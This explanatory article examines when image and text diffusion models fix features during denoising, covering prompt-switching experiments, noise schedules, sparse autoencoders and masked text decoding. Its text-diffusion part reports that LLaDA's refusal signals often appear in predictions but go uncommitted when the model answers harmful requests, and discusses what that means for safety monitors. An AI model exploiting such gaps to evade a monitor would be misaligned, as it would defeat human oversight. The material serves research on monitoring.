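# When image diffusion models fix their decisions, and whether text diffusion can be monitored the same way

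## How diffusion models generate, and four senses in which a decision is fixed

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates an image, a video or a text by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX work this way. Diffusion language models came later. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) dates the first attempts to 2021, and companies now sell access to such models. Each pass of the model that reduces the noise is called a denoising step. A single output can take from a few steps to a thousand.

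Because the output takes shape gradually, features such as an object's position, a person's apparent age or a chatbot's refusal may become final at different times. Someone who wants to change the weather in a picture has to act before the weather is fixed, and a safety monitor that reads the early steps can only catch a decision that has left some trace there. When the edit or the monitor can work depends on what "fixed" means, and researchers use that word, along with "locked" and "committed", for several different things.

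### Gaussian diffusion for images

Training begins with corruption. Take a clean image x_0, written as a long list of numbers, and mix it with noise e, a list of the same length whose entries come from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · e

The number a_t falls from 1 (a clean image) to almost 0 (pure noise) as t rises. At a_t = 0.5, the image and the noise contribute equally to the variance. At a_t = 0.01, the image is at a tenth of its original strength and the noise is at nearly full strength.

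Going forwards takes no learning. The learned part is the way back. Developers show a neural network the noisy x_t, the noise level and usually a caption, and train it to guess e, with the squared error as the penalty. A guess at the noise, ê, immediately gives a guess at the picture, by rearranging the formula:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ê) / √a_t

This predicted clean image exists at every step, so it is an obvious thing to monitor, but it is blurry when x_t is mostly noise. The network is trained with squared error, so it learns to predict the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t. A very noisy x_t could have come from a great many images, and averaging them blurs the result. The prediction sharpens as the noise falls.

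A sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it gets ê from the network, computes the predicted clean image x̂_0, and mixes that with slightly less noise than before. A deterministic sampler (DDIM is the best known) reuses ê as the noise in the mix, so the next state is √a_s · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_s) · ê, where s is the next lower noise level. A stochastic sampler replaces part of ê with newly drawn noise at each step. The same trained network can be used with either kind of sampler, and the choice matters a good deal for what "fixed" can mean.

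Three refinements come up constantly. Most text-to-image systems do all of this in a latent space: an autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller grid of numbers, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the final grid back into pixels. Most also use classifier-free guidance. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

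ê = ê_without + w · (ê_with − ê_without)

Setting w = 1 gives the plain prompted model, and larger values push the image harder towards the prompt. The third refinement, rectified flow, is the basis of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, (1 − t) · x_0 + t · e, and trains the network to predict the direction from one end of the line to the other. The usual sampler then follows that direction without adding fresh noise.

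### Masked diffusion for text

Noise can't be added to a word by degrees, so the most common kind of text diffusion corrupts text by hiding tokens, the words or pieces of words in a model's vocabulary. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that many later studies examine. For each training text, they drew a noise level t at random between 0 and 1, masked each token independently with probability t, and trained the network to predict the masked tokens from the visible ones. At t = 0.3, about three tokens in ten are masked, and at t = 1, all of them are. The network uses the visible text on both sides of a masked token, whereas an autoregressive language model writes from left to right and uses only what came before.

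Generation starts from the prompt followed by a row of masks, whose length the user sets. To get from noise level t to a lower level s, the network predicts every masked token at once. The decoder (the procedure that runs the network and writes the text) then keeps a share 1 − s/t of those predictions and throws the rest away. Here is a six-word sentence in three steps, with invented confidences:

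| Step | Noise level | Best guesses at the masked positions | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 2/3 | The (0.90), dog (0.35), dog (0.60), slept (0.30), all (0.25), day (0.45) | The ___ dog ___ ___ ___ |
| 2 | 2/3 → 1/3 | old (0.40), slept (0.75), all (0.50), day (0.70) | The ___ dog slept ___ day |
| 3 | 1/3 → 0 | old (0.45), all (0.95) | The old dog slept all day |

At step 1, the best guess for the second word is "dog". The decoder discards that guess and writes "dog" as the third word instead. By step 2, the best guess for the second word is "old". A prediction made during generation is therefore much less fixed than a written word.

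The commitment policy is the rule that picks which positions to fill. The policy in the table picks by highest confidence. In theory LLaDA's choice should be random, to match its training, but *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training such models, notes that random choice performs poorly in practice. Other policies fill every position whose confidence passes a threshold, or divide the answer into blocks and complete them from left to right. Under any policy, the model chooses each word without taking account of the others filled in the same step. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that could begin "They sell" or "She sells". A decoder that fills both positions at once can produce "She sell".

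In a plain masked model that error stays, because the reverse process leaves a written token unchanged until the end. *LLaDA-V* (2025), a version of LLaDA that also takes images, specifies that only masks can change and that each stays a mask with probability s/t. Nie and colleagues call the discarding of predictions "remasking", which can be misleading because it only affects positions that were already masked.

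Wang, Schiff and colleagues use "remasking" in a stronger sense. At each step, their sampler, ReMDM, turns a written token back into a mask with some probability σ_t, and the network fills it again with more of the sentence in view. Setting σ_t to zero restores the plain model. Developers can make remasking more likely for tokens that the decoder wrote with low confidence, or delay it until a full draft exists. None of this requires retraining, so for the same weights, the sampler settings determine whether written words can still change.

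Two alternatives to masking are in use. Uniform diffusion replaces words with random words from the vocabulary, so any word can change at any step. Gaussian text diffusion turns each word into a vector of numbers (an embedding), adds noise to it the same way as for images, and converts the result back to words at the end.

Google's DiffusionGemma, introduced in June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, *DiffusionGemma*, 2026), is of the uniform kind. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026), it refines a block of 256 tokens at a time. At each step, the sampler accepts the tokens the network is least uncertain about, up to a fixed limit on their total uncertainty, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. An accepted token can still be replaced at a later step. Once a block is finished, it no longer changes and the model starts the next one.

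DiffusionGemma passes its predictions from each step to the next as an extra input, a technique called self-conditioning. The visible words are therefore only part of the model's state, and restarting a paused model faithfully requires copying those predictions too.

The startup Inception sells another current system, Mercury 3. Constantin (2026) reported on it in October in *Inception's Mercury 3*. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, Mercury 3 generates 1,068 tokens per second and is more than forty times the size of the first Mercury. LLaDA has also grown, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list a version with 100 billion parameters in *D²-Monitor*. Dieleman mentions a diffusion model from NVIDIA. Outsiders can use Mercury only through Inception's interface, so research on what happens inside text diffusion models relies on those with downloadable weights.

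### Readable, settled, locked, committed

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses the example prompt "a realistic photo of a person". Suppose we want to know whether the model has fixed, by step 10 of 50, that the person will be old.

The person's age is readable at step 10 if something in the model's state at that step predicts it better than the prompt alone does. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Accuracy alone doesn't show that the age is readable. If three photos in ten from this prompt show old people, a probe that always outputs "not old" is right 70 percent of the time without using the activations. And if the test set mixes this prompt with "a photo of a grandmother", a probe can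 score well just by recovering the prompt.

One way to test whether the age is settled is to copy the state at step 10 and finish the image fifty times, using the same prompt but fresh randomness each time. If 49 of the fifty people are old, old age is practically settled; if thirty are, it is only likely. Even if all fifty are old, the true rate of exceptions could be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With only twenty reruns that all agree, it could be as high as about 14 percent.

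A decision is locked against an intervention if the intervention would have changed it earlier in generation but no longer does. For example, if switching the prompt to "a realistic photo of an old person" at step 10 still produces a young person, but the same switch at the very start would have produced an old one, then age is locked against that switch. A stronger intervention might still change it, such as the same switch with higher guidance, which gives the new prompt more influence.

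A token in a text model is committed when no later step will revise it. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally. At each step the decoder selects some of the masked positions, copies the most probable token into each, and leaves every other position unchanged. In LLaDA, a "sorry" written this way is committed at once. In DiffusionGemma, a "sorry" in the middle of a block is not committed until the block freezes, and under ReMDM it is not committed while remasking is on. An image model never commits anything in this sense, since every number in the grid can change until the last step.

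These four do not always happen together. The clearest case is a deterministic sampler, which produces the same image every time it starts from the same noise and prompt. With the prompt given, the starting noise determines every detail, from the person's age to the wallpaper pattern, before the first step runs. It would be true but useless to say that the model fixes everything at step zero. LLaDA starts from masks instead of random noise, so if its decoder always takes the most probable token and always fills the most confident positions, the prompt alone determines the answer. Calling a decision "fixed" is therefore useful only relative to something that could have changed the outcome, either fresh randomness or an intervention.

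To measure when a feature settles under a deterministic image sampler, researchers have to add randomness, for example by switching to a stochastic sampler at step 10. Adding a lot of noise can change a feature that a smaller amount would leave intact, so a report that age "settles at step 10" is incomplete unless it names the sampler used for the reruns.

How settled a decision is limits how accurately a probe can read it. Let p be the probability, given the state at step 10 and the unchanged prompt, that the finished person is old. The age is settled when p is close to 0 or 1. A probe that sees only the state and the prompt has no access to the randomness still to come, so it cannot be right more often than the larger of p and 1 − p. At p = 0.7, the best possible probe is right 70 percent of the time on images in that state. A probe can therefore be weakly accurate well before the age is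 settled, but not near-perfect. A decision can also be settled without being readable, since reruns may agree completely while a simple probe finds nothing because the information is in a form it cannot use. Under a deterministic sampler, p is always 0 or 1, even in pure noise, so the limit is always 100 percent and does not constrain the probe.

A settled feature is not necessarily locked. All fifty reruns from step 10 may show a young adult, yet a switch to the "old person" prompt at that step may still succeed, because fresh noise and a new prompt affect the image differently. A feature can also seem locked when it isn't settled. A switch to a "left-handed person" prompt may fail at every step, including the first, because the model handles the word badly. An experimenter could then wrongly conclude that handedness was locked from the start, even though it still varies between reruns.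 Requiring the same switch to work at the beginning prevents this mistake.

Sammani and colleagues guard against a related mistake by redrawing any starting noise that leads to an old person even under the neutral prompt. With such noise, switching the prompt to "old" would seem to work at any step.

In text diffusion, the widest gap is between what the network predicts and what the decoder commits. Wang, Shi and colleagues found that when LLaDA ended up answering harmful requests, a refusal signal had appeared at some point in 98 percent of the generations, but the decoder had committed it in only 4.1 percent. Someone watching only the predictions would have wrongly expected a refusal nearly every time.

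Committing a word does not by itself settle the feature it suggests. "Sorry" suggests a refusal, but it can also open "Sorry for the wait, here are the instructions." A feature can also be settled before the decoder has committed anything. Asked for two plus two, a competent model will say four on every rerun from a fully masked answer, because the prompt has already settled the result.

Which sense matters depends on the task. For a monitor that only raises an alarm, it is enough that the feature is readable. Someone who wants to repair the output partway through generation needs to know whether the feature is locked against the specific repair they plan to make.

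### Step number and noise level are different clocks

A step number such as "step 10 of 50" shows how much of the computation is over but not how much noise is left, because the developer chooses the schedule that links the two. A classic image schedule adds noise in a thousand increments whose variance rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. Halfway through this schedule, a_t is about 0.08, which means the image accounts for only 8 percent of the variance. On a later schedule that follows a cosine curve, a_t is about 0.5 at the halfway point. If two equally skilled models both fix the layout when a_t reaches 0.3, the one on the cosine schedule will appear to fix it much earlier in the run.

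Sammani and colleagues found that a new concept has to be introduced earlier in rectified-flow models than in diffusion models. The two families also space their steps differently, so timesteps must be converted to noise levels before a difference in timing can be attributed to the models themselves.

For masked text, the noise level is the share of tokens still hidden. Nie and colleagues let the user choose the number of steps, so an answer of 128 tokens can take 128 steps or 16, and the first step can cover one token or eight. The measures of progress diverge further in DiffusionGemma. Its sampler allows 48 steps but stops when the network's average uncertainty is very low and its best guesses have stayed the same for two steps running, which happens after about 12 steps on average. The sampler's own time variable counts down evenly from 1 over the 48 steps, so it is at 0.77 on the twelfth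 step. Nominally, about three quarters of the noise should remain at that point, but the text is typically about finished. A monitor meant for the first tenth of generation would therefore see only one step, perhaps two.

Even the share of masks is an imperfect measure of progress. A decoder that fills the most confident positions first takes the easy words first, so a half-filled text can have well over half of its uncertainty left. A better common scale is how much information the noisy state gives about the finished output. Dieleman describes schedules for Gaussian text diffusion that adapt during training until each step removes about the same number of bits of uncertainty. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares masked, uniform and Gaussian diffusion by plotting each against the information that a noisy sample carries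 per position. It uses random strings of bits, for which this quantity is easy to compute. On that axis, the critical window, the narrow range of noise levels in which the outcome goes from open to settled, is centred on the same value for all three, though it is much narrower for masked diffusion. Nobody has an equally clean measure for real text, but the share of masks or the average uncertainty of the predictions is still a better basis for comparison than a step number.

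Papers also count time in different directions, which causes misreadings. Nie and colleagues count down from t = 1 (all masks) to 0. Many papers on flow models count up from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). Liu and colleagues number their steps so that step 1 is the last one before the text is finished. Wang, Shi and colleagues count down from T to 0 in their formulas but count up in their experiments, where they intervene at "step 1", the first step after the fully masked start. From here on, early means close to pure noise or fully masked text, and late means close to the finished output, whichever way a paper counts.

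## Changing the prompt partway through generation

Switching the prompt partway through generation, as in the test of whether a person's age is locked, requires no training and no access to the model's activations. Sammani and colleagues call this method prompt-conditioned intervention. In *Concept Insertion Success over Time in Diffusion Models through Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (ICLR 2026), they applied it to about 800 concept descriptions in five image models.

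### How the measurement works

Suppose the concept is glasses. The experimenter first discards any starting noise that produces glasses under the base prompt, "a realistic photo of a person". From noise that passes this check, the model generates with the base prompt until step t_s, when the experimenter switches to "a realistic photo of a person wearing glasses" for the remaining steps. The experimenter then asks a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, whether the person in the finished image is wearing glasses.

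Concept insertion success is the share of starting noises for which the inserted concept appears in the finished image. Sammani and colleagues used 100 starting noises per concept description and tried the switch at every step, producing a curve that falls as the switch moves later. With 50 steps, 800 descriptions and 100 noises, this requires about four million finished images per model. Testing fewer switch points is a reasonable way to reduce this number, because averaging over many noises smooths the curve anyway.

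They define τ as the timestep divided by 1,000, so τ falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, and a larger τ means an earlier point in generation. The 50 percent crossing, τ_50, is the smallest τ, and so the latest point, at which switching the prompt still gives an insertion success of at least 50 percent. A crossing of 0.46 means that the model has completed 54 percent of its steps, or 27 out of 50. The 70 percent crossing, τ_70, always comes earlier in the run, and the gap between the two shows how quickly success falls as the switch is delayed.

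Of the five models, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and PixArt-alpha are older-style diffusion models, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev use rectified flow. The concepts range from animals and clothing to seasons and painting styles, each in eight contexts, such as a river in a landscape and a river in a street. Some concepts, like mountains in a landscape, appear so often without being requested that screening leaves too few usable noises. In those cases, Sammani and colleagues also put the concept in a negative prompt, which replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance and pushes the image away from the concept.

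Researchers had switched prompts before, mostly to edit images. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, kept a picture's composition by reusing the original run's attention maps, which link words to image regions, for a chosen share of the steps. When they reused the maps at every step, a prompt asking for a car could produce a bicycle. Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022), in *eDiff-I*, found that the new prompt had no visible effect when used for only the last 7 percent of steps, but completely determined what the image showed when used for the last 60 percent. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave a person a smile without changing the person's identity by introducing the new prompt at 0.7 of the timestep range, counting down from noise.

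### Weather before faces, faces before earrings

Time of day, weather, season, colour and style lock early in all five models. The curves for these attributes drop steeply, so switching the prompt a few steps late will probably fail. Age and gender lock around the middle, and in SD 2.1 and SDXL, ethnicity tends to lock later than both. Accessories are usually the last human feature to lock.

Sammani and colleagues describe the early group as global properties of the scene. Weather and season fit that description, but the colour question concerned a single object, asking whether "the table in the image" was red or some other colour. A model fixing the whole scene before its parts therefore can't by itself explain why colour locks early.

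For accessories, the crossings are as follows:

| Model | 50% crossing (τ) | Steps already done | 70% crossing (τ) | Steps already done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 0.46 | 54% | 0.58 | 42% |
| SDXL | 0.41 | 59% | 0.53 | 47% |
| SD 3.5 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.62 | 38% |

Physical traits in SD 3.5 have a 50 percent crossing of 0.69, about eight steps earlier than accessories in a 50-step run. So although most human features in this model are fixed early, a prompt change near the halfway point can still add a hat.

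These are averages over many concepts and contexts, and a single curve is noisier. With 100 starting noises, a measured success rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 40 to 60 percent. Given the slope of the SD 2.1 accessory curve, the crossing is uncertain by about three steps in either direction, so a gap of one or two steps between two individual concepts is weak evidence of a real difference.

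*Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025), from another group, has an example that fits the same order. Given the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", FLUX.1-dev produced a night scene with a moon, presumably because howling wolves and bats usually appear with both. When the researchers started with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switched to the full prompt later, the scene stayed in daylight and the animals became a wolf and a bat. The time of day was already fixed at the switch, but the species of the animals could still change.

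The staggered timing also appears in a model that doesn't use denoising. *ATLAS* (2026) reports a prompt-switching test on a visual autoregressive model, which builds an image from a coarse grid to finer ones. Colour, object identity, style and texture all followed a new prompt that arrived after the coarsest grid, but lost their sensitivity to prompt changes at different scales after that. The test used only ten prompt pairs per property, but it suggests that working from coarse to fine may be enough to produce this kind of order.

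### The same concept can lock at different times

In SDXL, the new prompt generally has to come earlier when it asks for a less usual pairing. Sammani and colleagues found many examples in individual curves. A horse has to be added to a living room scene earlier than a cat. A baby can be added later in a playground than at a bus stop, and the reverse is true of a teenager. Scrubs lock earlier on a person in the street than on one in a hospital, while a suit locks earlier in the hospital. Gender locks earlier for a female football player than for a male one, and earlier for a male cashier than for a female one.

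A likely reason for the horse result is lack of space. By the middle of the run, the living room already has a sofa and a floor. A cat can fit into a patch the size of a cushion, but a horse needs room that the furniture already occupies. Huberman and colleagues show the same effect with a snowman in a desert, which came out smaller when it was added to the prompt at step 5 of 50 than when it was there from the start. They also found that a placeholder of the right shape can hold the space, as the bird did for the bat. But when the placeholder for the bat was an animal that doesn't fly, the final image had no flying animal, only a sitting wolf with bat's wings.

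Space doesn't explain the clothing result, since scrubs and a suit cover the same part of the picture. Some of the context effect may come from measuring every concept against the same 50 percent line. Suppose two concepts become harder to insert at the same pace, but when prompted from the start, the model draws one correctly every time and the other only 60 percent of the time. The first crosses the line after losing half of its initial success, and the second after losing a sixth. The second will seem to lock much earlier only because the model is worse at drawing it. Image models tend to get unusual pairings wrong, so this would affect them most. Dividing each curve by its value for a switch at the very start would remove this effect, and anyone repeating the measurement should report that version too.

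Sammani and colleagues do not define a crossing for a curve that never reaches the level, so the category averages exclude the hardest concepts.

How late a prompt change can still take effect depends on the content. In SDXL, a new style has no effect on a bowl of fruit from about the halfway point, but it can still change a kitchen interior later than that. The timing for age is much the same in different settings. Concepts can also affect one another's timing. Of five pairs that Sammani and colleagues inserted together in SD 2.1, most behaved as they did alone, but "female" and "sketch" could both be inserted later when combined.

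Ruan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Thats Rare Is Lost*, faced the same problem when using prompt switching to draw rare things. To get a horned elephant, their method starts with the easier prompt "a horned animal" and switches during the run. The image may lack horns if the switch comes too early, or fail to show an elephant if it comes too late. The best moment varied with the prompt and the model, so instead of following a fixed schedule, the method compares the network's predictions under the two prompts at each step. It switches once the difference, relative to the size of the first prediction, falls below a threshold.

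### An earlier switch changes more of the picture

Switching prompts at the first step gives the new concept the best chance of appearing, but an early switch also changes everything else in the image that is not yet fixed. Sammani and colleagues measured these side effects on 88 pairs of prompts with 20 starting noises each, for a total of 1,760 edited images. They chose when to make each switch from the insertion curve for that kind of concept, and scored the results with CLIP, a network that places images and texts on a common scale. For comparison, they ran two editing methods, Stable Flow and Prompt-to-Prompt combined with null-text inversion, which recovers the noise behind an existing image.

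| Switch at | Similarity to the unedited image | Agreement between the change made and the change requested |
|---|---|---|
| 30% insertion success | 0.934 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| 60% | 0.863 | 0.153 |
| 70% | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 0.768 | 0.196 |
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.867 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.063 |

Moving the switch earlier, from the 30 percent point to the 90 percent point, nearly doubles the agreement with the requested change but preserves steadily less of the original picture. Sammani and colleagues recommend the range between 50 and 70 percent and conclude that it outperforms both other methods on all their measures. That holds only for the 50 percent setting. At 60 and 70 percent, the edits are stronger, but the images resemble the originals slightly less than those from null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt. At 50 percent,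 the concept fails to appear about half the time, which is a drawback for anyone making a single image.

The same trade-off appears in newer models that edit a photo according to an instruction. For a few steps, Troeshestova, Ustyuzhanin and Kastryulin (2026), in *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing*, removed the photo from the model's input and replaced the instruction with a caption of the desired result, then restored both. Doing this for six of the 50 steps, after the first ten, improved edit quality in all three models tested. In the 9-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2 Klein, the share of edits judged correct rose from 78 to 81 percent. Structural similarity to the original outside the edited area fell from 0.94 to 0.90, although an AI judge asked about unintended changes lowered its rating only from 8.70 to 8.54 out of 10. Starting the interval earlier or making it longer produced better-looking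 images that kept less of the source.

### How a switching test can mislead

After a switch at step 40 of 50, only ten steps use the new prompt. If no glasses appear, the face may already be fixed, or ten steps may be too few at that guidance strength. Sammani and colleagues kept each model's released guidance setting and a fixed number of steps, so their curves can't distinguish between these explanations.

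Moving a window of constant length along the run is a better test. Troeshestova and colleagues did this with windows of four different lengths, and each time the effect faded to nothing as the window approached the end. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) describes a comparable test on models from which developers had tried to erase a concept, in which the intervention pushed the model's activations back towards that concept. Pushing during the first 25 of 50 steps had a mean success rate of 0.19, against 0.09 for the last 25 and 0.24 for the whole run. So early steps count for more on average, even when the number of steps is equal. The order reversed in 12 of the 72 tests, six of which concerned the style of the painter Seurat. In one of those six, the second half alone succeeded at a rate of 0.88 and the first half at 0.06. Yet in an example from *DifFRACT* (2026), which used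 the four-step model FLUX.1-schnell, suppressing the activations for "watercolor" removed the style when done during the first two steps and made no difference during the last two. Evidence from prompt switching that style locks early may not hold for other interventions.

Sammani and colleagues also tested removing a concept, starting with it in the prompt and then dropping it. In SD 2.1 and SDXL, deletion generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion did. (Their deletion score counts the images in which the concept survives, so a low score means success.) They suggest that the first steps prime the model towards the concept. The neutral prompt also does little to remove it, since an old person with wrinkles still fits "a photo of a person". *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) reports consistent evidence from experiments that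 removed the prompt's influence after a chosen step. In those experiments, the prompt had most of its effect early in the run.

A negative prompt steers the model away from a concept. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (Ban, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that it takes effect later than an ordinary prompt in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 steps. With "glasses" in the ordinary prompt, the model's attention for that word reached the face within four steps. With "glasses" in the negative prompt, it took until the eighth step, because a face has to form before anything can be removed from it. Applying the negative prompt only once the object had nearly formed changed little but fine detail. Applying it only during the first three steps could add glasses to someone who would otherwise have had none.

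This also affects the screening of starting noise. For common concepts, Sammani and colleagues used negative prompts to keep the base image neutral, but Ban and colleagues' evidence suggests that such an image may already be pushed away from the concept or even contain a trace of it. Screening also rejects more starting noises for some concepts than for others. Hardly any generated living rooms contain a horse, so nearly every starting noise passes. For landscapes, only the unusual noises that produce no mountain pass, and mountains may be harder to add to those images.

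The vision-language model also makes mistakes. If it misses 20 percent of real glasses and reports glasses on 10 percent of bare faces, a true success rate of p is measured as 0.1 + 0.7p, so a measured 50 percent means a true 57 percent. Missed objects make a feature seem to lock too early, so if the checker overlooks small accessories, they can be added even later than the table suggests. Sammani and colleagues compared four checkers on animals in SD 2.1 and got nearly identical curves. Rewording the base prompt also didn't change the overall pattern. Agreement on animals is weaker evidence that a checker is reliable for ethnicity. "Asian" seemed insertable unusually late in SDXL, but a checker that applies that label too readily would produce the same result. The yes-or-no answers also don't record size or quality, so a tiny snowman counts as much as a large one.

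The least secure of these findings is Sammani and colleagues' conclusion that rectified-flow models lock concepts earlier. *CAST* (2026) reports results that seem to agree. In three recent models, SD 3.5 Large, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, the match between the predicted clean image and the prompt climbs steeply in the first 10 to 20 percent of denoising and then levels off. But both results depend on how each model's timesteps map to noise levels. At the accessory crossing in SD 2.1, τ = 0.46, the noise schedule puts a_t at about 0.33. The image is then at 0.58 of its full strength and the noise at 0.82, a ratio of 0.71. In a rectified-flow model the ratio is (1 − t)/t, which is also 0.71 at t = 0.59. So if both models locked accessories at the same noise level, the crossings would be 0.46 and 0.59, and the rectified-flow model would look earlier only because its timesteps map to noise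 levels differently.

SD 3.5's actual crossing is 0.53. If that number is its noise level, SD 3.5 locks accessories slightly later than SD 2.1. But it may be the fraction of steps left, because Sammani and colleagues define τ by evenly spaced steps and kept each model's original scheduler. SD 3.5's default scheduler takes more of its steps at high noise, so with 53 percent of the steps left, its noise level t is about 0.77, which would mean it locks accessories earlier than SD 2.1. Plotting insertion success against the image-to-noise ratio would show which is right, though resolution would still complicate the comparison because a larger image stays recognisable under more noise.

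## Reading and editing the model's activations

Switching the prompt shows when a request comes too late, but not what the model has already computed by then. Researchers look for that in the activations. They test whether a feature is readable at a given step by predicting the finished image from the activations, and whether the feature can still be changed by altering them. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) applies both tests to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a 2022 model.

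### What a sparse autoencoder does

At each location in the image, a layer of Stable Diffusion holds 1,280 numbers. One number on its own rarely means anything a person could name. The usual explanation is that the model stores many more concepts than it has numbers, each as a direction, which is a particular mixture of all 1,280. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find those directions. From the numbers x at one location, it computes

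z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc · (x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b

The list z has 5,120 entries, one per direction. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the largest 10 or 20. The second line rebuilds x by adding up the remaining directions, each multiplied by its entry in z. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error between x̂ and x. Because only a few directions can be active at any one location, training favors directions that are useful repeatedly, and many of these match things like grass, buildings or faces. An extra term in the loss trains long-unused directions to reduce the remaining error, because otherwise many would never become active.

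Tinaz and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.4 to generate images from 200,000 captions, in 50 steps with DDIM, the deterministic sampler. The model is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then enlarges it. They recorded what three of its blocks added to the activations and trained a separate autoencoder for each block at the first, middle and final steps. One of these blocks is at the bottleneck, where the grid is only 8 by 8. There, 20 directions reproduced 63 percent of the variance at the first step and 57 percent at the middle and final steps. These autoencoders missed more than a third of the variance, so an object can leave a trace in the activations that they don't detect.

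Earlier work on activations mostly studied what each part of the network does. *Unraveling the Temporal Dynamics of the Unet in Diffusion Models* (Prasad, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed blocks and connections from the image generator GLIDE at chosen steps and compared the results with its normal output. Leaving out the redundant parts made generation about 27 percent faster. *Revelio* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to several architectures, layers and timesteps. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) applied them to SDXL Turbo, which needs only a few steps, and found that composition came before material and style, though this order ran across the network's layers rather than across denoising steps.

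### Layout in the first step

The directions come without names, so Tinaz and colleagues generated 40,000 more images and ran vision models to identify and outline the objects in each one. When the area where a direction was active overlapped well enough with an object's outline, they added the object's name to that direction's list. One direction collected "lawn", "golf course", "grass" and "football field". The names for the first step also come from finished images, so a first-step direction called "tree" was active where a tree later appeared, even though the image was still almost pure noise at that step.

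They then tried to predict where each noun in 5,000 new captions would appear in the image. At each location, they looked up the names of the most active directions and marked the location if those names were close in meaning to the noun. They compared the marked area with the object's outline in the finished image using intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They excluded nouns that the vision models couldn't find in the finished image.

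At the first step, the average overlap with the reference outlines at the bottleneck was about 0.26, although the predicted clean image showed nothing recognisable at that point. Accuracy rose until the middle step and then levelled off, partly because the reference outlines contained errors.

Two areas of equal size with an overlap score of 0.26 share about 41 percent of their area. The object is therefore in roughly the right place, but its outline is poor. Some of the error comes from the 8-by-8 grid, since the blocks with finer grids scored higher.

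It's harder to tell how much of the 0.26 comes from the activations. Tinaz and colleagues report neither a chance level nor the score of a guess from the prompt alone, and both could be high. For an object that fills a quarter of the picture, marking a random quarter gives an overlap of about 0.14, and marking the whole picture gives 0.25. For an object that fills a tenth, marking a random tenth gives about 0.05, and marking the whole picture gives 0.10. Captions also reveal some of the layout. One example is "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background", and anyone could guess that the dirt is at the bottom. Some directions were active only in one corner or along one edge, whatever the picture showed. If a direction that is active along the top edge is labeled "sky", it will predict the sky correctly without using any information about the particular image.

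A simple control would be to score each prediction against a second image generated from the same caption but different starting noise. If the overlap stayed near 0.26, the activations would provide no information beyond the caption.

### How much the starting noise decides

Before the first step, the model has only the prompt and the starting noise. If the first-step activations contain more information about the layout than the prompt does, the extra information must come from the noise. Experiments on the noise can therefore supply part of the missing control.

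Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Crystal Ball Hypothesis in diffusion models*, trained an object detector to predict from the starting noise where a sports ball would appear. It scored 0.325 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts a box as correct when its overlap with the real one is at least 0.5. They then shuffled the ball positions among the noises and retrained the detector, so that it could learn only where balls usually appear, and it scored 0.201. The noise therefore contains information about position, but knowing the usual positions accounts for more than half of the score. When the detector also had to name the object, its score fell to 0.091, which suggests that a patch of noise affects where an object appears but has little effect on what it is.

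When Ban and colleagues cut patches that attract objects out of one noise and pasted them into another, an object usually appeared at the new position more often than with random patches. They also tested prompts that ask for an object "on the right side". The object appeared there in 64 percent of images when the noise also favoured the right. When the noise favoured the left, the object was on the right in 35 percent of images and on the left in 33 percent, and the rest had two objects or no clear answer.

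Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, measured how much of an image's composition stays the same when the noise or the prompt changes. They shrank pairs of images to 24-by-24 greyscale thumbnails and correlated them. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which they prompted for between 12 and 30 copies of an everyday object. With the same prompt and new noise, the correlation was 0.10. With the same noise and a different number in the prompt, it was 0.70. For prompts as plain as "a photo of twelve" of something, the noise determines far more of the layout than the words do. Most of the noise has little effect on the layout, though. When Yue and Vance replaced all detail in the noise finer than an eighth of the picture, which makes up 98 percent of the noise's variance, the correlation was still 0.74.

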